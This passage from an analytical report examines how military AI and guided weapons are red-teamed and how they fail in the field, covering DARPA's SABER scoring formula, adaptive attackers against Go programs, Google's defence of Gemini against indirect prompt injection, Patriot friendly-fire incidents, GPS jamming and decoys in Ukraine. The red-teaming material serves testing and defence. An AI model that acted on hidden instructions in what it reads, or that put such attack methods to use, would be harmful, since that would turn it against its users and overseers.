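The programme was due to end in fiscal 2024. In March 2024, DARPA official Matt Turek said it had built state-of-the-art defences and passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office (DefenseScoop, *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, 2024). He gave no figures for how well the defences withstand an attacker who knows about them. The Go results are a reason to want those figures, because all three Go defences looked good until somebody trained a new attacker.

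Google had a similar experience defending its Gemini chatbot against instructions that attackers hide in text the chatbot reads. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) says that fixed attacks are a valuable baseline but can overestimate security, because a capable attacker will adapt to the defence. One advantage of fixed attacks for weapons testers is that the same set can be run against every version of the software, so a change in the score reflects a change in the weapon. With an adaptive red team, a worse result may only mean that the team has improved.

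DARPA's second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to build such a team. DARPA's *SABER* says that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and that the battlefield risks to AI "remain largely unknown". The programme's red team may combine physical deception, cyberattacks, electronic warfare and attacks on the AI itself. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, told SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the AI model, when an enemy could also attack sensors, data links or the surroundings.

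Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, sets out two nine-month exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle, and in the second it tries to make a drone fail in reconnaissance or strike missions. Each exercise has four experiments, in months 1, 3, 6 and 9, and the red team receives a score each time:

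R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

P is the share of the system's normal performance that remains under attack. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled to be comparable, and the weights θ add up to 1. The programme's target is a 40% rise in R between the first experiment and the last, so its planners expect a first attempt to underestimate what a red team can do.

R accounts for the attacker's time and cost, which most laboratory studies ignore, but a higher R can mean either that an attack does more harm or that it takes less time and costs less. Suppose P has a weight of 0.5, T and C have weights of 0.25 each, and an attack cuts a vehicle's average speed from 20 to 8 km/h, so that P is 0.4. If T and C are both 0.6, R is 2. Halving both the time and the cost raises R to about 2.9, an increase of 43%, although the vehicle's average speed is still 8 km/h. Testers who want to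 estimate the highest failure probability an enemy can cause would need P, T and C separately.

SABER has not yet shown how serious the problem is. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year contract that includes field tests. As of early December, DARPA does not appear to have published results from the ground-vehicle exercise or the drone exercise. If the 24-month schedule started in February, the first would end around March 2027 and the second around the end of that year. In Europe, Sofia and colleagues still list adversarial testing of military AI among the things to establish in 2026 and 2027.

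### When the red team fails

The nine rounds of Go training are evidence on whether testers may stop after a red team fails. In rounds 5, 6 and 8, the attacker did rather poorly against the version it had trained to beat. A tester watching one of those rounds could have concluded that the defence had worked. But those attackers had stopped improving too soon. The final attacker beat all three versions, even when they searched heavily, and Tseng and colleagues conclude that these versions were no more robust than the last version.

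Tseng and colleagues also trained two separate attackers against the final version, and both stopped improving without learning to beat it at high levels of search. But the attacker from the ninth round won 42% of games against the same program even when the program used still more search. This attacker may have succeeded because it had developed through all the earlier rounds. An enemy who has fought several generations of a weapon might have a similar advantage over a red team that has tested only the latest one.

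A failed attack should therefore lower testers' suspicion, but not by much. If three misses in nine rounds are typical, an attacker overlooks an existing weakness about a third of the time. Testers who began 90% sure that a weapon had a weakness of this kind should still be 75% sure after one attack fails. Bringing the figure below 5% would take five failed attacks in all, each by an independent attacker. The Go attackers all used the same training method, so their misses were probably related.

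Effort-based stopping rules estimate an upper limit on the enemy's chance of success from how much work attackers have done without succeeding. They depend on attackers who keep producing new ideas. The attackers in rounds 5, 6 and 8 could have added computing time while adding very little evidence. Testers can partly guard against this by recording whether the team is still trying different kinds of attack, and by starting some teams from scratch and others from attacks that worked on earlier versions. They can also give a red team an older version of the weapon with a known pocket of failures, without telling the team what those failures are. If the team does not find that pocket, its failure to break the current version is no reason to stop testing.

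## What fielded systems show

Weapons in service have failed both in ordinary conditions and in conditions an enemy created. For a few of these weapons, official inquiries or leaked assessments give enough detail to examine what failed, whether testers had tried the weapon in those conditions, and how long it took to find and fix the problem.

### Patriot and friendly aircraft in 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets, killing three airmen.

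The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado's transponder did not respond to the coded challenge that would have identified it as friendly, most likely because its power supply had failed. The battery had no codes for a simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used, and its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the aircraft's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and fired in "perceived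 self-defense" (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004)).

Iraq did not create these conditions, but planning for enemies contributed to the failure. Programmers had based the computer's criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, which made the criteria so broad that a landing aircraft could meet them. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. A threat model that is too broad can therefore cause failures in likely conditions, as well as adding to the cost of testing.

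After the Tornado was shot down, commanders ordered launchers onto standby so that somebody could take a second look before firing, but on 2 April a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an Army psychologist's account of 35 years working on the system, explains that radar interference had produced a false missile track. An officer told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because they were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, a route to a mistaken launch that the standby order had left open. The interceptor then searched for a missile that did not exist and found the jet. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all taken the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile.

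Testers had already found much of this problem. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, reports that a series of operational tests had shown the Patriot misclassifying what it tracked. Developers never fully fixed the fault, and crews did not learn about it in training. The Army assumed that operators would compensate, but nobody tested that assumption. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) acknowledged that earlier exercises and tests in the region had positively identified too few aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, was "puzzled as to why this deficiency never garners enough resolve" for a lasting repair of the transponder system.

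The exact combination of faults that killed the Tornado's crew may have been new, but the main faults were not undiscovered. Acting on results the Army already had would probably have helped more than further searching.

The failure rate depends on whether one counts flights, observations or engagements. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, and Patriots shot down roughly 1 in 20,000. The Defense Science Board estimated that the Patriot batteries, about 60 in all, had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, which puts the failure rate at less than one in a million observations. But US Patriot units made only 11 engagements, and two of them (18%) were against friendly aircraft.

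The board also found that the Patriot's operating methods suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile engaged. Conditions differed from those expected from the first day of the war, without any trick by the enemy. To show at 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 1 in 20,000, testers would have needed about 60,000 flights without a failure, more flights than the whole air campaign provided.

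The Air Force stopped the shootings after the second one by forbidding Patriot units to fire without its specific authority. This was fast but took the system largely out of the fight, and a lasting repair took much longer. When the Army tested new software in about 2006, friendly shootdowns and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley. He wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of later upgrades, especially when events departed from the script.

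Other air defence systems have made similar mistakes more recently. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit another aircraft. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes this to many problems, some of them systemic.

### Satellite-guided weapons under jamming

The clearest record of failures caused by an enemy comes from Ukraine. The weapons involved fly to coordinates that a person enters, so they do not select targets, but their failures are still useful evidence of how quickly an enemy can find a weakness in a guidance system and exploit it on a large scale.

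Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers by GPS. Ukrainian analysts studied nearly 3,000 of these shells and found that the share hitting their targets fell from 55% in January 2023 to 6% in August, according to New York Times figures repeated by Kyiv Post. The analysts blamed Russian jamming. The cost of each successful strike rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million. Two artillery commanders said the Ukrainian military had stopped using the shells as a result (The Japan Times, 2024).

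*Too Critical to Fail* (Patt, 2024), testimony to a congressional subcommittee, gives a much faster decline, from 70% to 6% in six weeks. Patt credits the figures to Jack Watling, a land-warfare researcher. The slower decline has better support because the Ukrainian analysts relied on direct observation of many shells. But The Washington Post, which obtained the confidential assessments, notes that troops fired far fewer shells later in the period and that many of the impacts were not observed.

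*Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1*, a summary by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), covers trials of one version of the shell in Arizona in early 2014. The shells met their accuracy requirement of 10 metres with or without GPS jamming, and the median miss for all shells was 2 metres. The summary does not describe the jammers, and it is unclear whether Ukraine fired the same version. But the 2014 results were evidently a poor guide to how the shell would perform against the jamming Russia used in 2023. A list of tested conditions that includes jamming is of little use unless it also gives the power, number and methods of the jammers.

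In January, before the decline, 45% of the shells were already missing their targets. Kyiv Post lists other possible causes, including wrong target coordinates, errors in target height, and crews skipping some of the programming. If these errors caused all the January misses and stayed as common, they could account for up to 45 of the 94 misses per 100 shells in August. Russian jamming may already have caused some of the January misses, so the true number could be much lower.

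Ukraine began using the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a kit that adds satellite guidance to an ordinary bomb, in February 2023. According to The Washington Post, its success rate fell within weeks, with bombs missing by between 20 metres and more than a kilometre. The United States and manufacturers delivered kits more resistant to jamming in May, but Russia stepped up its countermeasures, and the success rate reached a low in July. It was still above 60% for much of the year. *Jamming JDAM*, published in June 2023 by the British defence institute RUSI, describes leaked US documents that also suggested jamming was having an effect.

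Engineers had expected JDAM bombs to lose their satellite signal sometimes. The US Air Force says that a JDAM without GPS should usually land within 30 metres of its target if the aircraft gives it a good starting position and the flight is short. Misses of a kilometre suggest that something else also went wrong. False satellite signals could have misdirected the bombs, or Ukraine's Soviet-designed jets may have given them poor starting data. Testing each fault separately would not reveal how they combine.

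The GBU-39, a small American bomb, did better when dropped from aircraft, with a hit rate of nearly 90% according to Ukrainian assessments. A ground-launched version of the same bomb proved ineffective. Jamming was one of several causes, and a US official mentioned tactical and logistical problems with a weapon that experts took to be the ground-launched version. Testers could not have relied on results from the air-launched version to predict how the ground-launched one would perform.

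### Decoys and altered targets

Decoys need less equipment than jamming. The Kyiv Independent's *Washington Post* (2022) reports that Ukraine built wooden replicas of American rocket launchers in 2022, and that they drew at least ten Russian Kalibr cruise missiles within a few weeks, according to an official who spoke to The Washington Post. Ukrinform's *Russia destroyed hundreds of Ukrainian decoy weapons* quotes a manufacturer's spokesman as saying that a decoy was worth making if it was destroyed, and cites CNN for the total in its title.

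People chose many of these targets, so the missiles may have flown where their operators sent them. The deception still worked much like pocket B, the cheap decoy arrangement in the earlier example, because within weeks the replicas were common enough to draw a noticeable number of expensive missiles.

Russia also uses decoys in the air. It launched 5,131 Shahed-type drones in December 2025, according to *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026). Only 3,065 were strike drones, and the other 40% were decoys. A test team preparing an automatic air defence gun for Ukraine would now have to treat decoys as an ordinary condition, even though an enemy creates them.

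Russian crews have also altered real targets. In autumn 2023, satellite images showed car tyres covering the wings of bombers at Engels air base. At about the same time, reports emerged that Ukraine was using missiles that match camera images to stored pictures. A year later Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*. She warned that if retraining a model takes six months, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. Her remarks are good evidence that tyres can confuse such models, but she did not describe a particular missile that missed because of them.

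In 2026 Russian troops began painting vehicles in "zebra" stripes to confuse Ukrainian drones that use AI. Chapple's *Камуфляж «зебри»* ("Zebra camouflage") quotes the view that a pattern missing from a drone's database will make the drone less effective. That is plausible, but it needs measurements to support it, because printed patterns failed to hide a Jeep from an aerial detector in one trial.

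### Drones that find their own targets

Many newer attack drones use terminal guidance, in which software tracks the target through a camera during the last part of the flight, so the drone no longer needs a radio link to its operator when jamming would do the most harm. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) ("Development can no longer be stopped") describes the growing use of AI-equipped drones on both sides. It also explains why jamming may become less effective and what dummy targets can achieve.

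Russia has applied a similar idea to navigation. Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that the drones can now compare the ground below with stored map images, which makes them less dependent on satellite signals that Ukraine can jam. But the new method may fail when snow, smoke or a flooded field makes the ground look different from the stored images, so testers would have to check ordinary conditions for failures again after a change meant to counter jamming.

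An enemy can also recover a drone's software from its wreckage. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found a commercial Nvidia computer in the wreckage of such a drone and could read its unencrypted object-recognition code. Outsiders cannot tell from the deaths whether the drone struck what its designers intended. But an enemy with a working copy of the software could try out deceptions in simulation, so testers would have to assume a far higher probability that the enemy will discover a failure than they would for a sealed munition.

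Some deceptions need no special technology. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recalls that his first task at a command post in Pokrovsk in January 2025 was to make a fake radio call, because his unit knew that Russian forces were listening. A weapon that used intercepted radio traffic to help locate targets could be fooled the same way.

There are still no public figures for how often autonomous drones choose the wrong target, either in ordinary conditions or when an enemy tries to deceive them. The available evidence on these drones supports claims about how fast the technology changes and how much of it an enemy can recover, but it is not enough to estimate a failure rate.

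### Software flaws as a comparison

Software security has much better counts. By mid-November 2026, more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to a count by the security firm VulnCheck, reported that month by the French news site Clubic. Attackers exploited about 1.4% of them.

That is about 1,400 flaws. A defender who repaired flaws in random order would fix about 70 unexploited ones for each exploited one, which is a strong reason to work out which flaws an attacker can use. However, the total more than doubled while the exploited share stayed about the same, so the number of exploited flaws also more than doubled. The 1.4% also leaves out flaws that attackers have found and kept secret, which are the closest equivalent of a missed pocket that an enemy already knows about.

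Two studies from 2017 estimated how often a second party finds the same software flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, examined more than 200 flaws from a private stockpile, many of them still unknown to the public. It estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such flaws within a year, and that a flaw takes 6.9 years on average to become public. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software such as web browsers and Android phones. It found that at least two parties independently discovered 15% to 20% of them within a year.

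The stockpile's owners presumably kept flaws that others were unlikely to find, while many people constantly search browsers and phones for flaws, so both estimates may be right for the kind of flaw each covers. Flaws in a weapon's secret software seem closer to those in the stockpile, until the enemy recovers a readable copy of the software. Both studies predate the AI tools that now find many flaws. If attackers and defenders use similar models, they may find the same flaws more often than they did in 2017, but this is a guess.

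At 5.7% a year, the chance that somebody else discovers a given flaw within ten years is about 44%. At 15% a year it is about 80%. These rates probably overstate the danger from pockets that testers have missed, because the two studies covered only flaws that somebody had found, and because the second finder may be friendly. But even a tenth of the lower rate would give a 5.6% chance over ten years, well above the 0.42% at which pocket B outranked pocket A (low sun on wet ground) in the combined score. The software evidence therefore supports repairing B first, at least when an informed enemy could use it as often as the example assumes.

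### What the record leaves out

Counts of published cases would be a poor guide to which kind of failure does more harm. When a battery shoots down a friendly jet, the pilot's own service notices and an inquiry follows, but a missile that destroys a wooden decoy launcher may be recorded by its owner as a success. If investigators recognised nine in ten friendly shootdowns but only one in ten strikes on decoys, equal numbers in the published record would mean that decoy strikes were actually nine times as common.

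Almost all the evidence on decoys comes from the side that used them, which has reasons to exaggerate. The Ukrainian officials who discussed jamming with The Washington Post hoped to draw attention to their forces' needs. Secrecy can also hide failures, since the full Defense Science Board report on Patriot remains classified and armies rarely publish how often their weapons miss.

The Patriot's more recent record shows that good counts can also be hard to interpret. Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles fell from about 37% in August 2025 to 6% in September, according to a Financial Times investigation cited by Army Recognition. A US inspector general's report, quoted by Janes, attributes Ukraine's difficulties earlier that year to Russian improvements, including changes to the missiles' trajectory and manoeuvrability.

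RUSI's *Iskander* gives reason to treat average interception rates with caution. From June to September, Ukraine intercepted 67 of 179 ballistic missiles (37%), but 52 of those interceptions came in just six attacks. In 36 of the 50 attacks (72%), it intercepted none. If each missile had an independent 37% chance of being intercepted, at most 63% of attacks would be expected to pass without an interception, even if every attack consisted of a single missile. Many of the missiles may have flown at places that no Patriot protected, so a monthly average can change sharply without any change in the weapon. RUSI considers a steeper trajectory and better decoys plausible explanations for the decline in the interception rate and thinks larger salvos an unlikely one, but reaches no firm conclusion.

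Despite these limits, the cases suggest that ordinary conditions and enemy action cause different numbers and kinds of failure. Ordinary conditions produced the best-documented deaths, from faults that testers had largely found. Enemy action produced far more failures, and it made weapons perform poorly that had done well in tests or in their first months of use. The jamming figures mostly concern weapons that missed, which is usually less serious than attacking the wrong people. A planner concerned mainly with unintended engagements would therefore give more weight to shooting down a friendly jet than to wasting a shell.

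### How long a test result stays valid

Patt told Congress that a radio in Ukraine lasts about three months before its users must reprogram or replace it, and that a new weapon is most effective for about two weeks before countermeasures emerge. These are round figures from one witness. In the better-documented cases, this period ranges from weeks to months.

| Measure | Countermeasure | Time until it lost much of its effect |
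| --- | --- | --- |
| Excalibur shells in Ukraine | Jamming | About seven months, or six weeks by Patt's account |
| First JDAM kits | Jamming | Weeks |
| Improved JDAM kits | More jamming | About two months |
| Radios | Jamming adapted to them | About three months |

Some protections against jamming last longer. British Storm Shadow missiles are less susceptible because they use two navigation systems besides GPS, one of which matches the terrain below to a stored map. But Ukrainian officials expected even the weapons that worked in spring 2024 to become less effective within a year.

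Countermeasures also lose effectiveness over time. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports a large improvement in accuracy in 2026, which researchers attribute to modernised satellite equipment. Ukraine's interception rate for long-range drones fell from 98% in February 2025 to as low as 80% in October, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. The share getting through therefore rose as much as tenfold, from 2% to 20%.

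At this pace, a single decision to stop testing cannot cover a weapon's service life. Suppose red teams have shown that an enemy has at most a 5% chance of finding a usable failure in one three-month round of adaptation. If the enemy makes a fresh attempt of the same size in each of the 20 rounds over five years, its overall chance of success could be as high as 64%. Keeping the five-year chance to 5% would take 20 times as much testing at the start, or about 1,170 times the enemy's effort in one round. Even then, the 5% limit would hold only if the enemy's methods became no more productive after testing ended.

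Test results for ordinary conditions stay valid longer than results for conditions an enemy creates, because weather and light do not change in response to the weapon. They can still become invalid immediately when a force moves to another theatre or gives the weapon another job, as happened with the Patriot in 2003. The part of a test report about the enemy probably needs a fixed expiry date as well as triggers for retesting.

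Retesting also has to be fast enough to be useful. The Excalibur trials ended in February 2014, and the test office published its report nearly four months later, on 18 June. A radio in Ukraine would have needed reprogramming before then. Patt says that Ukrainian units with their own programmers achieve about 50% efficiency with their drones, while units that depend on companies for changes struggle to reach 20%. He does not define efficiency, and units with programmers may be better in other ways. But the difference is a reason for planners to spend part of a test budget on detecting and repairing failures in the field, especially where an enemy will create a new failure as soon as engineers fix the last one.
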